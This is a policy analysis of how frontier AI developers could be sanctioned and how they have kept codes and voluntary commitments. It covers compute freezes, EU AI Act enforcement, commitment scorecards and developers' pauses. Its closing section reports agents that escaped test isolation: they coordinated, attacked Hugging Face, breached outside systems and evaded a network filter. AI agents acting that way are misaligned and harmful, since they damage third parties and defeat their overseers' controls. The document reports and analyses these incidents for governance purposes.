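Meta and SpaceX buy many of their chips from Nvidia, so a freeze on deliveries would slow them down. Nvidia would be reluctant to impose one, since its chief executive opposed even the White House's plan for a standards body. A freeze would have little effect on Google, which has its own chips, though it depends on outside manufacturers to make them.

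Anthropic and OpenAI would therefore have good reason to refuse to join a register that used compute as its main sanction. Restricting market access is fairer because Google also has to sell its models, so an order to withdraw a model would apply equally to Google and Anthropic.

### Published weights and foreign developers

The Fable order worked because Anthropic kept the only copies of the model. TechCentral contrasts this with Chinese laboratories such as Zhipu, whose founder argues that security comes from broad access. He released his latest model openly, so it cannot be recalled. Kimi K2.7 was among the models that reproduced Fable's exploit in Anthropic's tests, and its developer, the Chinese company Moonshot, usually publishes its weights. If those tests were sound, an attacker who lost access to Fable could have switched to Kimi.

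De-registration also threatens an open developer less, because a company that gives its model away may lose little revenue if American businesses stop using it.

An enforcer can restrict a model's market by placing duties on the people who run it. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes that national governments keep a register of frontier models and require third parties to check that a model is on it before they use it. Developers that failed to register would also pay a fine set as a percentage of their turnover. The proposed register would only collect information and could not grant or withdraw licences. If a register could remove models, the same duty on users would help enforce the removal.

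Thomas applies this idea to foreign models. His statute would bar cloud hosts and resellers from offering a foreign developer's closed model until the industry body had certified the version sold in the US. He admits that a determined individual could still access an uncertified model from abroad, but thinks businesses account for most of the use and much of the risk. He is probably right about accidents and faulty products, but his argument is less reassuring about deliberate attacks, since a criminal gang doesn't buy through approved channels. Hosts are a useful place to check the largest open models, which need expensive machines to run well, but smaller open models run on equipment that no host controls.

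Removal from a US register would do little harm to a Chinese developer with few American customers. Thomas expects the lasting solution to be reciprocity, in which each country tests its own companies' models and accepts the others' approvals. The EU can already restrict models in its own market, so a developer that defied the US might still be shut out of a large market if the two governments agreed about the danger.

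An American order cut off Fable for users worldwide, although other governments had no part in the decision. The European Commission warned that the controls shouldn't discriminate, and TechCentral points out that African governments would have no voice in Hassabis's proposed body either. Each shutdown gives foreign customers another reason to prefer a model that Washington can't switch off, and open Chinese models are the obvious choice. Frequent use of the sanction could therefore weaken it by shrinking the market that American developers stand to lose.

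### Customers who can't do without the service

The longer a model has been on sale, the harder it is to withdraw. A hospital that has used one for a year may have retrained its staff and dropped its old software.

Narrower sanctions, such as delaying the next model or barring new customers, avoid some of this harm. An enforcer can also exempt essential users, as the Commerce Department did when it restored Mythos to selected US organisations four days before it lifted the controls. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts had signed an open letter asking for the restrictions to end. Many defenders rely on these models to find flaws before attackers do, so a suspension meant to improve security can also weaken it.

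If a breach poses no immediate danger, 60 days' notice of a suspension would also help, by giving customers time to test a replacement. The developer could use that time to lobby, so the order should state in advance what would cancel it. When the danger is immediate, there is no time for notice, and customers are protected only if they have already prepared. Sector regulators could require hospitals and power companies to keep a second supplier ready, much as they require backup generators. If customers can switch quickly, a suspension does less harm to the public, and the developer is more likely to believe it will be imposed.

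### Who checks the official with the switch

A government that can turn off a model for safety reasons could also use that power for other purposes. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank quoted by TechCentral, warned that the Fable order had become "a standing policy tool" for use against any company that became inconvenient. Kessler confirmed that other departments hadn't reviewed the letter and that BIS didn't have to ask them to. Members of Congress from both parties questioned the agency's approach. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee, complained that private letters to single companies were replacing rules that apply to everyone.

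Anthropic wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models, but through a statutory process that was transparent, fair and grounded in technical facts. Such a process would need at least a published order, reasons, an end date or a condition for lifting the order, and a quick hearing before someone other than the official who signed the order. Attackers could learn the jailbreak from the published reasons, so the technical details would have to stay confidential until the developer had fixed the fault.

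It would also require an agreed measure of how bad a fault is. After the shutdown Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It would score a jailbreak on four points:

- how far it takes the user beyond what existing tools can do;
- how many different kinds of attack it works for;
- how much effort it takes to turn into a real attack;
- how easily someone else could find it.

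By Anthropic's account, the Amazon jailbreak would score low on at least the first point, because weaker models could do the same things. Officials might have scored it differently, but they would at least have been arguing about a stated question. An enforcer could also attach a response to each level of the scale, from a deadline for a repair up to immediate withdrawal. However, the developers are writing the scale themselves, and it covers only jailbreaks. It can't be used to rate an agent that breaks out of a test, which was the summer's other cause for alarm.

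### Which sanctions are usable, and by whom

| Sanction | Who could impose it | Harm to existing customers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay a new release | A federal agency; an industry body if the developer has agreed | Little | Misses models used only inside the company |
| Bar new customers | The same | Little | Small loss for a developer with many customers |
| Refuse new computing capacity | Cloud and chip companies, under a public order or a contract | Little at first | Slow; hardly touches Google |
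| Halt training | A federal agency with new legal powers | Little | Hard to verify; can stop safety repairs |
| Withdraw one model | A federal agency | Moderate if older models remain | Can't recall published weights |
| Halt all service | A federal agency, in an emergency | Severe | Too costly to be believable for ordinary breaches |

Delaying a single model and withdrawing one are the strongest sanctions that have been used against a frontier developer, and in both cases the pressure came from the federal government. They also affect Google and Anthropic alike. BIS can use them again for now, but its legal theory might not hold up against a determined opponent, so a body that planned to rely on these sanctions would want Congress to provide a stronger legal basis.

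An industry body could order a developer to delay a model only under a contract, and a developer that had finished a valuable model might prefer to leave the body. The body's strongest practical option would be to give its evidence to an agency that can act, as INPO did with the Peach Bottom nuclear plant. Restricting compute is better reserved for a developer that ignores an order to delay. A freeze on new capacity would put pressure on Anthropic or OpenAI within months and on Meta more slowly, but the agency would have to go to court to act against Google.

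## How AI developers have kept to codes and voluntary commitments

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is the closest thing in AI to a working case of co-regulation. The European Commission approves the code, and developers can follow it to show that they comply with the law. The Commission can also already order a frontier model off the EU market.

### The European code and its signatories

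The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as large cyberattacks or loss of control over a model. A code of practice sets out how. Thirteen independent experts wrote it, with input from more than 1,000 companies, academics, campaigners and others, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). The Commission and a board of national officials then accepted it as adequate. Its chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all general-purpose models, while its chapter on safety and security applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models.

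Companies commented on drafts of the EU code but didn't control them, and no industry body enforces it. The signatories meet in a taskforce chaired by the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises model developers. Developers' record under the code can therefore show whether they follow rules that a public authority has approved, but not whether they would punish one another for breaking them.

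*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists 21 companies that signed all three chapters, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta announced on 18 July 2025 that it would not sign, according to UGGC Avocats' *AI Act*. DeepSeek, Alibaba and the other large Chinese developers are not on the list.

Meta did not sign the code but still has to obey the AI Act; signing changes how a company shows that it complies. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on the code, the Commission mainly checks whether signatories follow the code. A company that hasn't signed has to report its own measures and is expected to explain how they satisfy the law, for example by comparing them with the code's. It may also get more requests for information and for access to its models. A signatory can withdraw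 at any time, but it would then face the same closer scrutiny as Meta, whereas Northern & Shell had no regulator after it left Britain's press regulator.

A company's signature isn't good evidence that the code changed its behaviour. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all published safety frameworks before the experts finished drafting it, and much of the code's safety chapter builds on that practice. As with Responsible Care, the firms that joined already differed from the others.

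### From a question to a fine

The AI Office prefers to start with informal talks. The European Commission's explanation of its enforcement powers calls these technical compliance dialogues "a first tool of choice". If they aren't enough, the AI Act provides four formal powers, set out in Articles 91, 92, 93 and 101.

1. **Information request.** The Commission can demand a developer's safety documentation and anything else it needs to judge compliance. It has to give its reasons and a deadline.
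2. **Evaluation.** If the documents are insufficient, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, the AI Office can test the model itself or through independent experts. It can ask for the source code.
3. **Required measures.** The Commission can tell a developer to comply with specific duties or, after an evaluation has raised serious concern, to reduce a risk. It can also tell the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer may offer commitments instead, which the Commission can make binding.
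4. **Fine.** The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has to send the developer its preliminary findings and hear its defence first.

The Commission doesn't have to take these steps in order. It can fine a developer for an intentional or negligent breach without first requiring a remedy, and also for a misleading answer to an information request. A developer can challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase it, whereas the SEC can't increase fines in FINRA cases.

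The Commission has to take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine, so signatories get some credit. The €15 million floor matters only to companies with turnover below €500 million. For larger companies, 3% of turnover may be too little. It wouldn't deter the hypothetical developer tempted to skip a safety review, even if the Commission caught half of such breaches. The power to withdraw a model is therefore probably the more serious threat.

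### Four months of European enforcement

The Commission's enforcement powers under the EU AI Act began on 2 August 2026. Developers of older models generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026). Pour Demain, a think tank, wants at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030 (Lawfare, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*).

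The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within a month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. The earlier date is more likely because Mätzler's firm represents developers and dealt with the AI Office directly. In some of the requests, the Office asked leading developers about security, outside testing and monitoring after release. It sent others to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data and hadn't taken part in the informal talks.

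Those 30 companies are a better test of enforcement than the signatories. They hadn't met their duty to publish summaries when an authority with the power to fine them asked why. If most of them now publish summaries, the request is the most likely reason. But when Anthropic or OpenAI follows the code, nobody can tell whether it would have done the same without it.

By 31 July, the European Commission was in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic about the Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's disclosure that its own models had entered other organisations' systems during tests (The Financial Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). Both companies reportedly handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. This account comes from a Euronews report that Constantin (2026) relays in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*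 without having verified it.

On 6 November, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic more questions about AI incidents. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, confirmed that the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires. But the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that developers sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) relays the Commission's questions, which covered how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, what the companies had changed since, and reports that new models are getting harder to monitor.

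By 4 December the Commission had publicly used only the first of the four powers, requesting information. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports, from unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. A spokesperson would confirm only the requests for information. No report described an evaluation by the AI Office, a required measure or a fine under these powers.

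Any case would begin with an argument about whether the Act applies. It exempts research, and some lawyers think the exemption covers models in testing. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* accepts that the rules don't apply during a test, but argues that they do once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. Bloomberg's sources suggest another possible basis for a case, that the companies failed to assess the risks of their internal research. The incidents disclosed in July also happened before the Commission could enforce the Act, although the duties had applied since August 2025.

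Politics may slow the Commission too. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies after the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law. Soares also quotes Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates developers, who expects the first three to six months to set the tone for years. In November several groups and researchers urged EU leaders to support the full range of sanctions, up to removal from the market. In their letter, which Uuk summarises, they complain that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves.

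Comparing releases in Europe and elsewhere is one way to see the law's effect without relying on those declarations. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, expects that some advanced models may reach Europe a few weeks later than other markets while their developers finish the compliance work. If a company released the same model in the US first, that release would show what the company does without the rule. But commercial reasons can also delay a launch, so researchers would need to look at many releases.

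### Scoring the promises of 2023 and 2024

Outside Europe, most of the record concerns promises that no regulator enforces. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made eight commitments to the White House. These included letting outsiders test their models, protecting model weights from theft and publishing reports on what the models can do. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in 2024.

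Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani scored all 16 companies in a 2025 paper, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They turned each commitment into a list of specific actions and gave each company credit for the actions it had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 52%.

The companies did worst on protecting their model weights. The average score was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero, so the other five averaged about 54%. But a company that protects its weights well and publishes nothing about it scores zero, just like a company with no protection. Some secrecy is reasonable, since details of the defences would help a thief. The paper's low scores are therefore better evidence of poor disclosure than of broken promises. The high scores don't prove much about the effect of the promises either, because OpenAI was already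 publishing reports on its models before it made its White House commitments.

The promises made at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024 were more specific. Sixteen companies, and later four more, agreed to publish safety frameworks by February 2025 that defined the level of risk each company would consider intolerable. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risk below that level.

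By the end of 2025, the nonprofit METR had counted 12 published safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scored the 12 against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best practice found among the 12 on each criterion would have scored 52%. Companies generally hadn't quantified the risk they would tolerate or specified when they would stop development, although both were an important part of what they had promised in Seoul.

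That study judged what the companies had written. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that favours stricter regulation, tries to judge conduct as well. For the December 2025 edition of its *AI Safety Index*, a panel of experts graded eight developers using 35 indicators. Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and the other five, including xAI and Meta, were in the D range. The panel relied largely on public documents and companies' answers to a questionnaire, which again favours companies that disclose more. Still, other reviewers have produced similar rankings, and the gap between the top three and the rest is too wide for disclosure alone to explain.

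It is easier to judge whether a developer met a deadline than to grade how well it kept its commitments. xAI published a draft safety framework in February 2025 and promised a final version within three months. It missed the 10 May deadline and published the framework in August. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 and published its first safety report on the model about three weeks later. Google considered the early version experimental, but 60 British parliamentarians later signed a letter calling the delay a breach of the Seoul commitments. Neither company faced a penalty, because the commitments gave no one the power to impose one.

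### The Frontier Model Forum

The companies already had an industry association, the Frontier Model Forum, that could in principle have complained. Amazon and Meta joined it in 2024, bringing its membership to six. The Forum publishes technical guidance on subjects such as testing for biological risks and runs a fund for safety research. In 2025 its members signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in their models.

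That agreement could be useful in an emergency, since a flaw in one company's safeguards may exist in another's. But nothing the Forum has published gives it power to inspect, fine or suspend a member. It requires applicants to show a commitment to safety, so it could presumably reject one that doesn't. It has no record of removing a member for breaking a promise, and neither Google's late report nor the 2026 incidents led to a public rebuke.

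The Forum's silence may be partly deliberate, because members probably share embarrassing information more freely with a body that can't use it against them. Aviation safety programmes often separate confidential reporting from punishment for the same reason. If the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI gets disciplinary powers, its founders may want to leave information-sharing with the Forum.

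### Promises that changed when rivals caught up

Developers can also avoid breaking a promise by rewriting it. In February 2025 Google DeepMind said in its revised framework that its adoption of some safeguards might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones. In April OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework, which sets out its safety thresholds, allowing it to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises to announce any such change and to check first that it wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

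Anthropic's policy had been the strictest. From September 2023, its Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. The policy did constrain Anthropic in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with heavier protections because it couldn't rule out that the model would help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. But eight days before the launch, Anthropic had narrowed the security standard that the release would trigger, so that the standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders. The company may have had a good technical reason, but if an outside body had set the rule, that body would have had to agree to the change.

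In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the pledge to pause. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that, under version 3.0 of the policy, the company would no longer hold back a dangerous model if the company lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic instead promised to report regularly on the risks of its models and publish a list of safety goals.

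Anthropic's main reason was that if careful developers stop and careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace, and the world may end up less safe. It also said that tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that governments had shown less interest in safety rules than it had hoped when it wrote the first version, and that one company alone might be unable to build some of the protections planned for the most capable models.

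That argument is hard to dismiss, and it is the standard case for a common rule with an enforcer. It also means that the original pledge would have failed in the situation it was written for. A company with a long lead loses little by pausing, so the pledge mattered only when rivals were close. By the time they were, Anthropic had decided that keeping it would do more harm than good. The new position is hard to reconcile with the promise in Seoul, which had no exception for a close race.

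California now gives such policies some legal force. A large developer that fails to follow its own published framework can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. But the developer may change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The risk of a penalty also gives developers a reason to write frameworks that are easy to comply with.

Competition can also lead developers to promise more. When Amodei pledged in September to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic, Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Such a promise is easy to make, and whether it changes anything depends on what the evaluators are allowed to see.

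### After the agents broke out

Incidents in summer 2026 tested all of these arrangements at once. METR's investigators found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files during a cybersecurity evaluation. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations in misconfigured tests going back to April. In one case, a malicious software package ran on 15 systems.

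Both companies then stopped some of their work. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, and reports by Reuters, Axios and the Associated Press. Astra is the model OpenAI released in September. Reinforcement learning is training that rewards a model for successful attempts at a task.

| Reported in 2026 | Developer | What it stopped | When it would resume |
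|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI | Internal work on Astra that didn't meet its tightened controls | Once the work met the controls |
| 18 August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning for models meant for release; its largest planned training run | After two weeks; the large run restarted on 28 August |
| 31 August | Anthropic | Cybersecurity tests by outside evaluators; riskier training environments | The training environments after several weeks |
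| 25 September | OpenAI | Other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | When OpenAI was confident in additional safeguards |
| 28 September | OpenAI | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No date given |

The companies made every one of these decisions themselves. The first comes closest to following a rule, since OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards during development once a model reaches its "Critical" level of danger, and OpenAI couldn't rule out that Astra had reached that level. But OpenAI wrote the rule, assessed the model and decided when the controls were good enough.

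AI commitments may have had little to do with the other pauses. Breaking into another company's computers is already a crime in the US, and a developer whose agents have done it once has strong legal and commercial reasons to pause before they do it again. Anthropic paused six months after removing the pledge to pause from its policy. This shows that a developer may withdraw a promise before it has to keep it, and may also stop work without having promised to, although Anthropic's pause was far narrower than a halt to all training.

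These pauses made OpenAI give up a product launch in a fast-moving market, which is more than most industry bodies have ever got from a member of that size. But nobody outside OpenAI had to approve the restart of its largest training run on 28 August, or could confirm that the machines had been idle during the pause. At Peach Bottom, by contrast, the utility couldn't restart its reactors until the Nuclear Regulatory Commission was satisfied. On 20 September, after OpenAI's restart, an agent in a training run got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot.

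Outsiders mostly demanded information. Like the European Commission, the FTC and Senator Josh Hawley opened investigations, and Virkkunen said several US states had too. METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, published findings on the Hugging Face attack but couldn't order a remedy. The government order that shut down Fable 5 in June concerned a jailbreak, not an escaped agent. The White House accord came only at the end of September and has no penalties. No report up to 4 December described an industry body sanctioning either company.

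Even the count of incidents depends heavily on the developers. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible. The European code gives a signatory five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after it becomes aware of its model's involvement, so a developer that monitors its agents badly can report late without missing the deadline. A developer that searches its old logs will also find more incidents than one that doesn't, so a low count is weak evidence of safety until someone outside the company can search the logs.
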